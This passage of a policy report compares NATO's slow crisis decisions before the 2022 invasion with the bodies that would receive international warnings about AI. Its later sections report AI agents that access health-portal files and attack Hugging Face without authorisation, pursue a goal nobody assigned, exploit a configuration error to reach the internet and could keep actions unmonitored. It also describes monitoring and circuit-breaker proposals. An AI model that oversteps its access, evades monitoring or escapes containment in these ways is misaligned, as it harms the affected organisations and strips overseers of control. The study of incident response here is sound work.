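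Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that autumn, and invaded on 24 February 2022. For *From "Brain Dead" to Crisis Forum*, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed NATO officials about why the alliance's posture changed so little between the first buildup and the invasion. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch research institute, published the interviews without naming the officials.

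Procedure was only part of the explanation. Ukraine was not a member, so the danger to it seemed less urgent in Brussels, and the allies were busy withdrawing from Afghanistan in the spring and summer of 2021. A larger military response would have needed the agreement of all 30 governments, which officials did not expect to get.

The allies then spent months disagreeing about what Russia intended, though, as in 1968, they could agree on what Moscow was able to do. In November 2021 American officials told them, with high confidence, that Russia meant to invade. A NATO intelligence centre set up that month gave weekly briefings on the build-up. One official remembered showing allies the numbers and being asked, "But why would Putin do this?" Analysts could answer only by describing what they saw.

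The Ukrainian government was publicly playing down the danger, which gave doubters another reason to wait. The forecast that came with the accurate warning also slowed the response. According to one of the officials, American assessments predicted that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours, and allies saw little point in helping a country they thought had no chance.

Sweijs and colleagues also found that some governments had to give up more than others to believe the warning. It confirmed what Poland and Latvia already thought of Russia. France and Germany had spent years on diplomacy with Moscow, and accepting the intelligence meant admitting that much of their policy had rested on a mistake. The 1975 model counts the harm of a false alarm, but it has no term for the harm that a true alarm did to some governments.

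According to the officials, a consensus that war was coming formed only about a month before the invasion. In mid-January, crisis meetings became more frequent and staff began rereading their crisis response manuals, though one official's description suggests that only a few people did. Planners at SHAPE had also started preparing without formal authority. The United States put 8,500 of its own troops on heightened alert, which needed no allied decision.

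NATO's public warnings to Russia hardly changed over these months. In *Deterrence Warning Messages*, Michaels (2025) reviewed statements by governments and international organisations and found that their threats became only slightly more severe as the Russian force grew. NATO threatened military consequences only for an attack on its own territory. An official told Sweijs and colleagues that the allies avoided military threats over Ukraine so as not to weaken their promise to one another.

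These interviews took place after everyone knew the outcome, and hindsight seems to have shaped some of the memories. One official said that a large-scale invasion was "immediately clear" in April 2021. But an equally senior colleague recalled that NATO interpreted the build-up as coercion. Russia announced a partial withdrawal later that month and did not attack for another ten months.

The consensus rule also may not have caused much of the delay. A single decision-maker who thought Ukraine lay outside NATO's duties might have left the alliance's forces where they were. The rule probably mattered more to members on the eastern border, who believed the warning earlier and wanted reinforcements on their own soil.

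Monaghan and colleagues give a more favourable account, in which the new concept helped the allies respond quickly in 2021. Both accounts can be right, because patrols and surveillance fell within what SACEUR could already order, while larger changes had to wait. The concept's plan for crisis and war was itself still awaiting approval. In October 2021, according to The Alphen Group's *What is NATO Doing for You?* (2021), it had passed the Military Committee and was before the Council.

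### Eight hours on 24 February 2022

On the morning of the invasion, eight eastern allies asked for consultations under Article 4, and the Council activated NATO's defence plans at SACEUR's request. A senior military official told Sweijs and colleagues that approval took less than eight hours. In 1975 Brown and colleagues had expected governments to take eight to ten days.

The two figures measure different things, because the 1975 estimate was for a general mobilisation before an attack. In 2022 the attack had already begun, nobody doubted who was responsible, the plans were already written, and no government had to call up its reservists. Measured from the American briefings of November 2021, the decision took about three months.

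Officials also disagree about what the approval achieved. Monaghan and colleagues write that it placed the NATO Response Force, with more than 40,000 troops, under SACEUR's command for the first time. Another official told Sweijs and colleagues that the approval did not change the military's authority and that NATO did little in material terms in the first hours, days and weeks.

The troop numbers help to reconcile these statements. SACEUR could now call on a large force, and governments sent the part of it that they thought the situation required. National leaders agreed on 25 February to deploy parts of the force, and French troops began arriving in Romania within days. Soon after the invasion, NATO Allied Command Transformation counted about 15,000 troops under NATO command who were on the eastern flank or set to move there with the spearhead force, and more than 100 combat aircraft on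 alert.

The fast approval is good evidence for advance planning, since the Council could hardly have written and agreed a plan for moving forces across Europe in a morning. But it does little to show that the allies would agree as fast on the day before an attack.

### Plans and troops promised in advance

In 2023 the allies approved three regional defence plans, for the north, centre and south of Europe. In September 2022 General Christopher Cavoli, then SACEUR, had said that such plans were meant to guarantee a rapid response (Vandiver, 2022). More than 150,000 ground troops were on heightened alert in the east at the time.

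The plans save time by dividing the work beforehand. Allies tell SACEUR which units they would provide, and those units can train for a particular place. According to Covington, NATO wants at least 100 brigades, 1,400 fighter aircraft and 250 ships and submarines at high readiness. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that in July 2024 Cavoli was also assembling teams to inspect allied units. Inspectors can find out in peacetime whether a promised brigade is able to move, which SACEUR could not learn from a list of pledges.

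*NATO's revival of collective defence and the challenge of national commitments* argues that this way of securing national commitments seems to give NATO's military authorities, especially SACEUR, too much power, and calls for parliaments and the public to scrutinise it in detail. The legal objection is limited, because a government can still refuse to send its brigade. But ministers face heavy pressure to agree if a plan depends on that brigade, and parliaments cannot easily debate a commitment in a classified document.

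In July 2024 the Allied Reaction Force replaced the Response Force. It brings land, air, naval, cyber and special forces under one headquarters that stays together and trains as a unit, so NATO should need less time to assemble a force after the decision. In early 2025 about 10,000 troops from nine allies practised deploying it to south-eastern Europe in the exercise Steadfast Dart. Like REFORGER, the exercise tested the movement of forces but not the allied debate that would come before it.

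Permanent stationing avoids part of that argument. Germany is building up an armoured brigade in Lithuania, and Canada leads another allied brigade in Latvia. *Annual Battle Readiness on the Eastern Flank* (Filkászová, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank GLOBSEC, argues that such forces make the region less dependent on reinforcement during a crisis, but that without stored equipment, protected bases and an integrated command they could be largely symbolic. The Council keeps its authority, but stationing commits the government that sends the troops, because they would be in the path of an attack before the allies had met to discuss it.

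All these plans depend heavily on the United States. Ruiz Palmer and Simón list intelligence, air and missile defence, long-range weapons and transport among the areas in which NATO relies disproportionately on it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, used two scenarios in the Baltic region to argue that European governments should prepare for American help that is late, limited or absent. American hesitation could therefore delay a response even after the Council had agreed on one.

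### What SACEUR can order now

According to NATO, SACEUR answers to the Military Committee, which works under the Council's political authority. The detailed rules are classified, including those of a new military alert system that Covington mentions but does not describe. Public accounts from 2015 to early 2026 still give an outline of the rules.

| Step | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Patrols, surveillance and other peacetime "vigilance" activities | SACEUR, within the Strategic Directive |
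| Alerting, staging and preparing high-readiness troops | SACEUR, since 2015 |
| Sending elements of the reaction force to deter an attack in peacetime | SACEUR, under the rule reported for the earlier Response Force in 2024 |
| Intercepting an aircraft that enters allied airspace | NATO's air commanders, under a standing mission, within limits that governments set |
| Activating the defence plans | The Council |
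| Declaring that an attack falls under Article 5, the promise of mutual defence | The Council |
| Calling up reservists, and choosing what to contribute under Article 5 | Each government |

SACEUR can do more in the early days of a crisis without political approval than in 1962, but large and disruptive steps still require it. Even after the Council invokes Article 5, the treaty obliges each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary".

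On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. The pilots did not have to wait for a political meeting. The Council discussed the incursion the next morning at Poland's request under Article 4. The ambassadors met that quickly partly because their regular weekly meeting happened to fall on that day. On 12 September, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more aircraft and air defences to the eastern flank.

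On 19 September three Russian fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. Italian jets responded, again under existing authority. Estonia asked for consultations, and the Council held them on 23 September, four days later. It condemned the violation and said the allies would respond how and when they chose.

Neither meeting had to approve anything difficult. Article 4 requires the allies to consult, which they can do within hours or days without agreeing on any military step. The harder question that month was whether NATO should shoot down a crewed Russian aircraft. Some leaders, including President Trump, said it should, while others warned against being drawn into an escalation. Mark Rutte, the Secretary General, answered that commanders would decide in each case according to the threat. That kept the decision out of the Council, but it left a commander with minutes to decide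 a question on which governments had not agreed.

### Delay inside each country

Even when the Council agrees in a morning, national law can still delay action. Filkászová and colleagues rated countries on NATO's eastern side by how fast their political and legal systems could authorise military movements, let allied troops through and support them, with green as the fastest rating. Their index covers whether the government has authority in advance, the rules for foreign troops, the role of parliament, the structure for crisis decisions and political cohesion.

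| Country | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Green | The government can take emergency powers at once when the law's conditions are met, and parliament mostly reviews them afterwards |
| Estonia | Green | Legal triggers let ministers decide within hours |
| Poland | Green | The executive has broad powers, and parliament cannot block the first steps |
| Lithuania | Yellow | Ministries have to coordinate, and some steps need formal confirmation |
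| Latvia | Yellow | Several ministries and agencies confirm decisions one after another |
| Czechia | Yellow | The cabinet must usually approve, and parliament is informed or asked to endorse |

The Finnish arrangement resembles West Germany's reform of 1968. Parliament gives up its vote before the decision but keeps its power to review it afterwards. This suits a country where the parties agree about defence, as they largely do in Finland. It would be riskier where citizens did not trust the government with emergency powers.

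The ratings are judgements about laws and institutions, not timings of real decisions, so a planner cannot use them to work out whether a yellow country would be six hours or six days behind a green one. Slow authorisation may not be the main constraint either. One of the study's authors told Breaking Defense (2026) that "the real and serious gap" in many of these countries was in sustaining their forces, because of poor maintenance and transport.

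### A wargame without a Council

In December 2025 the German newspaper Die Welt and a wargaming centre at the armed forces' university in Hamburg simulated a Russian move into Lithuania. Press coverage treated the result as proof that NATO would decide too late. Alexander Gabuev, a Russia specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who played Vladimir Putin, described the game in Meduza's *He played Putin and broke NATO in three days* (2026).

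Sixteen people took part. Nine played the German government, three played the Kremlin, and the other four played NATO's Secretary General, the president of the European Commission, the American secretary of state and the Polish prime minister. The teams sat in separate rooms and gave their orders to moderators. Referees decided the results in rounds that covered three days.

In the scenario, Russia has signed a truce with Ukraine and is holding exercises in Belarus and in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of the country by Lithuania and Poland. Gabuev's team claimed that Lithuania was blocking supplies to Kaliningrad. The team used drones to control the area and mined the Polish-Lithuanian border before any troops crossed. Soldiers then entered with aid organisations and civilians and took the city of Marijampole. The initial force was only about 15,000 troops, according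 to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'*.

The Russian team also invited Washington to send 100 to 150 unarmed observers. The Americans declined, and Gabuev said everyone then understood that the United States would stay out. Poland mobilised and advanced to the border but did not cross it. RBC-Ukraine reported that the German brigade in Lithuania did not intervene, partly because drones had mined the roads from its base. Gabuev thought his opponents would have needed several days to assemble the whole alliance.

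The game cannot confirm that estimate. Its players represented only three of NATO's 32 governments, and none played Lithuania, which would have fought on its own territory from the first hour. That omission angered people in the Baltic states, and Euromaidan Press' *Enter the "gray zone"* (2026) objected that the game ignored their preparations. According to Gabuev, the organisers wanted to explore what was possible and test the German reaction, and the result on that narrower point was poor.

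The scenario also gave Germany very little warning. The game began with Russian forces already massed at the border and German commanders gathering for an emergency meeting. Gabuev said that in reality European governments would most likely have had intelligence reports and reacted sooner, and that he did not know what would have happened then. Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas of Lithuania went further, saying the allies would have enough warning to avoid such a situation. The experience of 2021 supports him on the intelligence but gives less reason to expect a timely reaction. The allies had at least three months of explicit warnings about Ukraine and agreed only in the last month that war was coming.

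## Who would receive an international warning about AI, and by what rule would they decide?

NATO's commanders knew to take a warning of attack to the Council, where every ally had a seat, and governments knew from the alert lists roughly what they might have to approve. A warning about artificial intelligence (AI) could go to at least six places, and governments have created all but one of them since November 2023. The warning might be that a model could help people make biological weapons, or that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were breaking into computers.

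A *consensus-bound recipient* is a body that receives warnings but can act on them only if all its members agree. Of the six, the channel between the United States and China comes closest, because both governments would have to agree to any joint step. The UN Security Council can act without unanimity, but any of its five permanent members can block action. The European Commission can use its powers over AI companies without any government's consent. The scientific reports carry no decision-making power, and the network of national AI institutes has no power over companies or governments.

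| Body | Who may warn | Who receives the warning | Must the recipient respond? | Decision rule | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The independent experts who write it | Governments and the public | No | The writers control the text; nobody decides on action | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The panel's 40 experts | All 193 UN members, who discuss its work at the Dialogue | No | Broad scientific agreement on findings; no vote on a response | None |
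| UN Security Council | Any UN member or the Secretary-General; scientists and company heads if invited | The Council's 15 members | It should meet if a member asks, but need not act | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Sanctions or force, if it finds a threat to peace |
| US–China incident channel | Either government | The other government | No known duty | Each government acts alone; joint steps need both | None of its own |
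| International network of AI safety institutes | Its member institutes | One another | No | Cooperation by agreement | None over companies or governments |
| EU AI Act | A scientific panel | The Commission's AI Office | No; the Commission "may" use its powers | The Commission decides, by majority if it votes | Demand information, test models, order safeguards, restrict or withdraw models, impose fines |

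### Scientists who can warn but not decide

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which came out in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so a minister who accepts every finding still has no proposal to approve. To report new findings sooner, its writers also published two short updates between editions, in October and November 2025.

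Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its members serve three years, independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plan a fuller one in 2027.

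Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This requirement makes the findings harder for a sceptical government to dismiss. It may also exclude early or disputed evidence, which is often the only evidence available when a warning is needed. The panel's press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), acknowledged that by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act on ...". Grabo had the same worry about waiting for certain proof of an attack.

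Governments discussed the preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for exchanging views, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to share, began four days after the meeting closed. A government that wanted to raise the attack at the Dialogue would have had to wait for the next meeting, due in New York in 2027.

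According to The Standard, the panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable new models. To judge a warning, they would have to rely on the panel, the companies or better-equipped governments, much as NATO's smaller members relied on American intelligence.

The international network of AI safety institutes has more of this expertise. Its members compare methods and run joint tests. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with institutes or similar offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among the founders. In December 2025 the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

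An institute could find a dangerous ability while testing a model before release, months before the evidence appeared in a scientific report. But the institutes often depend on voluntary agreements with companies for early access, and confidentiality may limit what they can pass on. Each also answers to its own government. Another member could receive the result but be unable to do anything about a model built abroad.

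### What the UN can decide

The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 members have a vote, does not need consensus. In November 2026 one of its committees approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the draft called for wider access to AI in developing countries and for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising it. CNews gives 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

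The draft passed in committee by majority vote despite objections from the United States and the European Union. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. China has another 15 per cent. A majority without those two countries could agree quickly on a response to an AI warning but would have little means of carrying it out. The Russian draft also excluded military uses, so it would not have covered every warning.

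The Security Council could go much further. If it found that an AI incident threatened international peace, it could authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Such a decision needs nine of the 15 votes, and fails if a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States) votes against it, though a permanent member can abstain without blocking it. The ten elected members have no veto, so the rule is looser than NATO's, which lets any member block a decision. But American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so the government most likely to be embarrassed by a warning could veto the response.

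Getting a warning heard is easier. The Council's president is supposed to call a meeting when any member asks for one, and permanent members cannot veto procedural questions such as the agenda. The Council can also invite outsiders. On 23 September 2026 it was briefed by Bengio and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Bengio said the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

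Amodei suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, he also wanted common standards for testing models and a system for notifying countries of serious AI incidents. Delangue asked for stronger standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. Both men were proposing future rules, not asking the Council to act against a particular model, so the meeting was a poor test of how it would handle an urgent warning.

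The Security Council briefing revealed a disagreement that would matter in an emergency. CNews reported that the American representative opposed global governance of AI and "shifting responsibility" to international organisations, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) also reported that members differed over how the international community should respond.

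The UN Security Council discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wrote of the 2025 debate that the technology was changing faster than diplomats could form a consensus. Latvia convened another debate, on technology and the resolution of conflicts, on 24 November 2026. India's ambassador said there that AI tools could help the UN anticipate crises, but warned about terrorists misusing them, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Regular debates may help governments understand one another's positions, but they do not establish in advance how the Council would respond to a particular warning.

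### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had tried to set up an emergency contact before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 hoping to discuss the loss of control over AI. The Chinese delegation treated the problem as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials tended to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

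The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Officials told the newspaper that this changed in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. On 25 September, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI".

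The announcement gave no starting date for the US-China channel, and neither government had made clear which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

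Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Trump, who had been reluctant to add AI guardrails in September, said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that neither the content nor the timetable was public. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments had not explained how they would check this. It is unclear whether the incident channel was working by then.

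One government could send an alert on its own, which should make the channel faster than any committee. However, an alert about a country's own model would reveal to a rival that something had gone wrong, and perhaps how, so officials would have a reason to wait until they were sure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

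Triolo also thought both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He suggested that a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had more serious harm in mind, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Triolo's threshold, the channel might carry frequent alerts about minor intrusions, while Chan's would let a government keep quiet about an agent that had entered a hospital's network but not yet done any damage.

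Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that agreement between leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. This seems right, because an official in Beijing who learned that an American company's AI agent was loose on Chinese networks would still need to know whom to ask for technical details and who in Washington could order the company to stop it.

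### The European Commission

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a panel of independent scientists can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model. The panel must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

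The Commission, the EU's executive, informs a board of representatives of the member states and may then investigate. It can demand documents from the company, and it can test the model itself or appoint experts to test it. If the investigation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The company may first be able to offer its own commitments in talks with the Commission's AI Office. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

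The Commission can act on an alert without a unanimous vote of the member states. The board is told about the alert but cannot veto the investigation. If the commissioners vote, a simple majority is enough. Of the six recipients, only the Commission has both a formal route for scientific warnings and its own power to act against a company.

The process could still be slow. Under the Act, the Commission "may" act on an alert but has no deadline for deciding, and a company can challenge a decision in court. The enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how long the steps would take.

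The Commission's reach is also limited, because it can keep a model off the European market but cannot switch off a computer in California or Shanghai. A warning may concern an unreleased model that a company is still testing, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. In that case, the government of the country where the company works would probably have to act first.

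### Where the time went in two incidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The delay was much shorter when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates that attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

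| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | 11 to 13 July |
| The affected side knew | By 10 September, when OpenAI told the government | By 16 July, when the company disclosed the attack |
| OpenAI knew its agents were involved | August | 20 July |
| From the start of the event to the last of these dates | 84 days | 9 days |

In the Medicare case, 44 to 74 days passed before OpenAI found out, depending on which day in August it did. It then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Even if OpenAI found out on August 1, more than half of the delay came before it had anything to report. No international decision rule contributed to the delay, because no international body had a warning to consider.

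Hugging Face, the victim, raised the alarm, and the public knew about the attack for four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. A rule that required only developers to report would have produced no report until 20 July. Requiring victims to report as well could have produced one by 16 July, although that report could not have identified the developer.

Existing reporting deadlines tend to run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on injury, catastrophic risk and loss of control, so it might not have covered files opened on a health portal. The EU's voluntary code of practice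 for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach.

If a five-day rule like the European one had applied to the Medicare incident, Australia would have heard five to 35 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI noticed. That would take better monitoring of agents, or a portal that detected the intrusion itself.

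The new channel between the United States and China would not have covered the Medicare incident, which involved an American company, OpenAI, and the Australian government. OpenAI told the government directly. Delangue spoke to the Security Council 69 days after his company's disclosure, at a general briefing where nobody asked the Council to respond to the attack.

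## What does NATO's experience imply for international AI warnings?

A body that needs every member's consent can act only when its most reluctant member agrees. Better detection lets members start earlier, but a government that fears the response more than the danger will still be reluctant. Members should therefore agree in advance how they will respond to a warning. If this argument from NATO's history is sound, governments that want a quick international response to a dangerous AI system need agreed rules as much as better tests.

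The claim about detection needs some qualification, because more information speeds up a decision mainly when governments lack facts. It helps much less when they disagree about what the facts mean or about the drawbacks of a response. Earlier intelligence would have helped the governments in the 1975 script, who spent most of their time waiting for clearer evidence. It would have made little difference over Turkey in 2003 or Ukraine in late 2021, when the allies broadly agreed on the facts.

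Earlier detection can also help even if governments decide no faster, because monitoring that doubles the warning time gives them more days to prepare. They would lose that gain if the next model developed twice as quickly, which is a good reason to speed up the decision too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty, with commentary, that offers rules of this kind. Major governments could sign it to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. It leaves many details for later, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left inspections to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. NATO's trouble with national reservations in 1962 was largely over such details.

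Governments may not agree on any rules until something has gone wrong. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a story in which countries shut down a dangerous AI system, delete every copy, treat the episode as a "warning shot" and then agree to restrict the training of new models. The report presents this as plausible, not as a forecast. In 2026 the attack on Hugging Face gave governments roughly this kind of warning. Four months later Washington and Beijing had announced an incident channel and unspecified guardrails but had not published any agreed limit on training.

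### What NATO had that AI governance lacks

SACEUR's job included recommending an alert, which gave the ambassadors a specific proposal to accept or refuse. Nobody has that job for AI. The UN's scientific panel published its first short brief on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found that the agents had collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel could issue this clear warning without any government's permission, but it did not give governments a proposal to approve.

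NATO also had a list of measures whose effects its officers broadly understood. If a government called up its reservists, for example, its units would be fuller a few days later. Governments have less idea what would stop a dangerous AI project. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects AI to keep improving under a limit on computing power, because developers would still find better training data and algorithms. Ministers could therefore agree unanimously on a measure and still not get the pause they wanted.

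The signs of danger are also less settled for AI. Western analysts knew that the Warsaw Pact could not attack in strength without moving supplies and calling up men, and they could watch for both without relying on Soviet disclosures. A company can train a dangerous model without any visible change to its data centre. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) points out that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least institutional incentive to report it.

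NATO's members also had a common opponent, and each was safer if the others were strong, whereas the United States and China are rivals in the technology they would be warning each other about. *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reported that the proposed channel could cover rogue AI anywhere in the world, as well as actions by autonomous systems that the other side might mistake for an attack. But China was less keen on slowing development, which it suspected could be a way to hamper Chinese AI.

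The two governments may still fear the same thing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of Chinese officials, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. This is an American official's account, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

These gaps suggest that an international response may face obstacles before governments try to reach consensus. Someone first has to notice the danger, report it and propose a measure that might work. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI took weeks to discover what its agent had done.

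AI companies can also act without waiting for governments. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. By that count, OpenAI paused training on the day of the incident. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it closed the several escape routes to the internet that they found.

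OpenAI also decided alone when to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Because a company needs nobody else's agreement, it can pause quickly and resume when it likes. Its competitors can keep training during the pause.

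### Graded stages

Gomez and colleagues designed an AI counterpart to NATO's stages, a flowchart of eight criteria that leads to one of three results. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

Some events go straight to the top stage before anyone has confirmed any harm. They include a model helping someone with a biological or chemical weapon, a developer losing control of a model, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The idea comes from international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox.

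Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten incidents. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They escalated a hacking campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude straight to the highest level. They issued an alert for a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably have counted as a loss of control, but only after someone had worked out whose they were.

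The trial showed several ways to miss a danger. According to the study, the EU AI Act and California's law mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. Under the study's interpretation of the California law, the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but never learn of the damage, and the victims may not know that a theft was involved.

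Many small harms can also add up without any single one reaching the threshold. At its peak, xAI's Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. The flowchart flagged this case because the images were assessed together. However, the study reports that the case did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so the result seems to have depended partly on judgement.

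For continuous harms, Gomez and colleagues propose setting a normal level and raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud this way. The method could miss a slow build-up like the one Davis feared from the Soviet Union, because people who recalculate the normal level every few months may get used to a steady rise.

Graded stages could also give governments more time to plan. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU's code of practice asks companies to estimate when they might develop models beyond their highest existing risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. Such an estimate is closer to strategic warning than an incident report is. But if a company underestimated its own progress, authorities would have too little time to prepare.

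### Authority given in advance

OpenAI has adopted a form of pre-delegation internally. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated systems monitor the activity of the company's models and are meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

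NATO did not go on alert if its members failed to decide, but at OpenAI a failure to decide stops the activity, so the people who want to continue have to make their case quickly. Governments could write a similar default into an agreement, such as requiring a company to suspend a particular model if nobody has explained a serious alert within a day.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes advance authority on a much larger scale. For accidental loss of control, where systems interact in ways nobody intended, it proposes automatic "circuit-breakers", like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For adversarial loss of control, where an AI deliberately works against people, it calls for officials to escalate step by step, with authorisation each time. It grades both kinds of response in three classes.

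| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches and isolation of the system | Closer monitoring and targeted isolation |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; controls on computing power | Shutting down networks; denying the AI computing power; international coordination |
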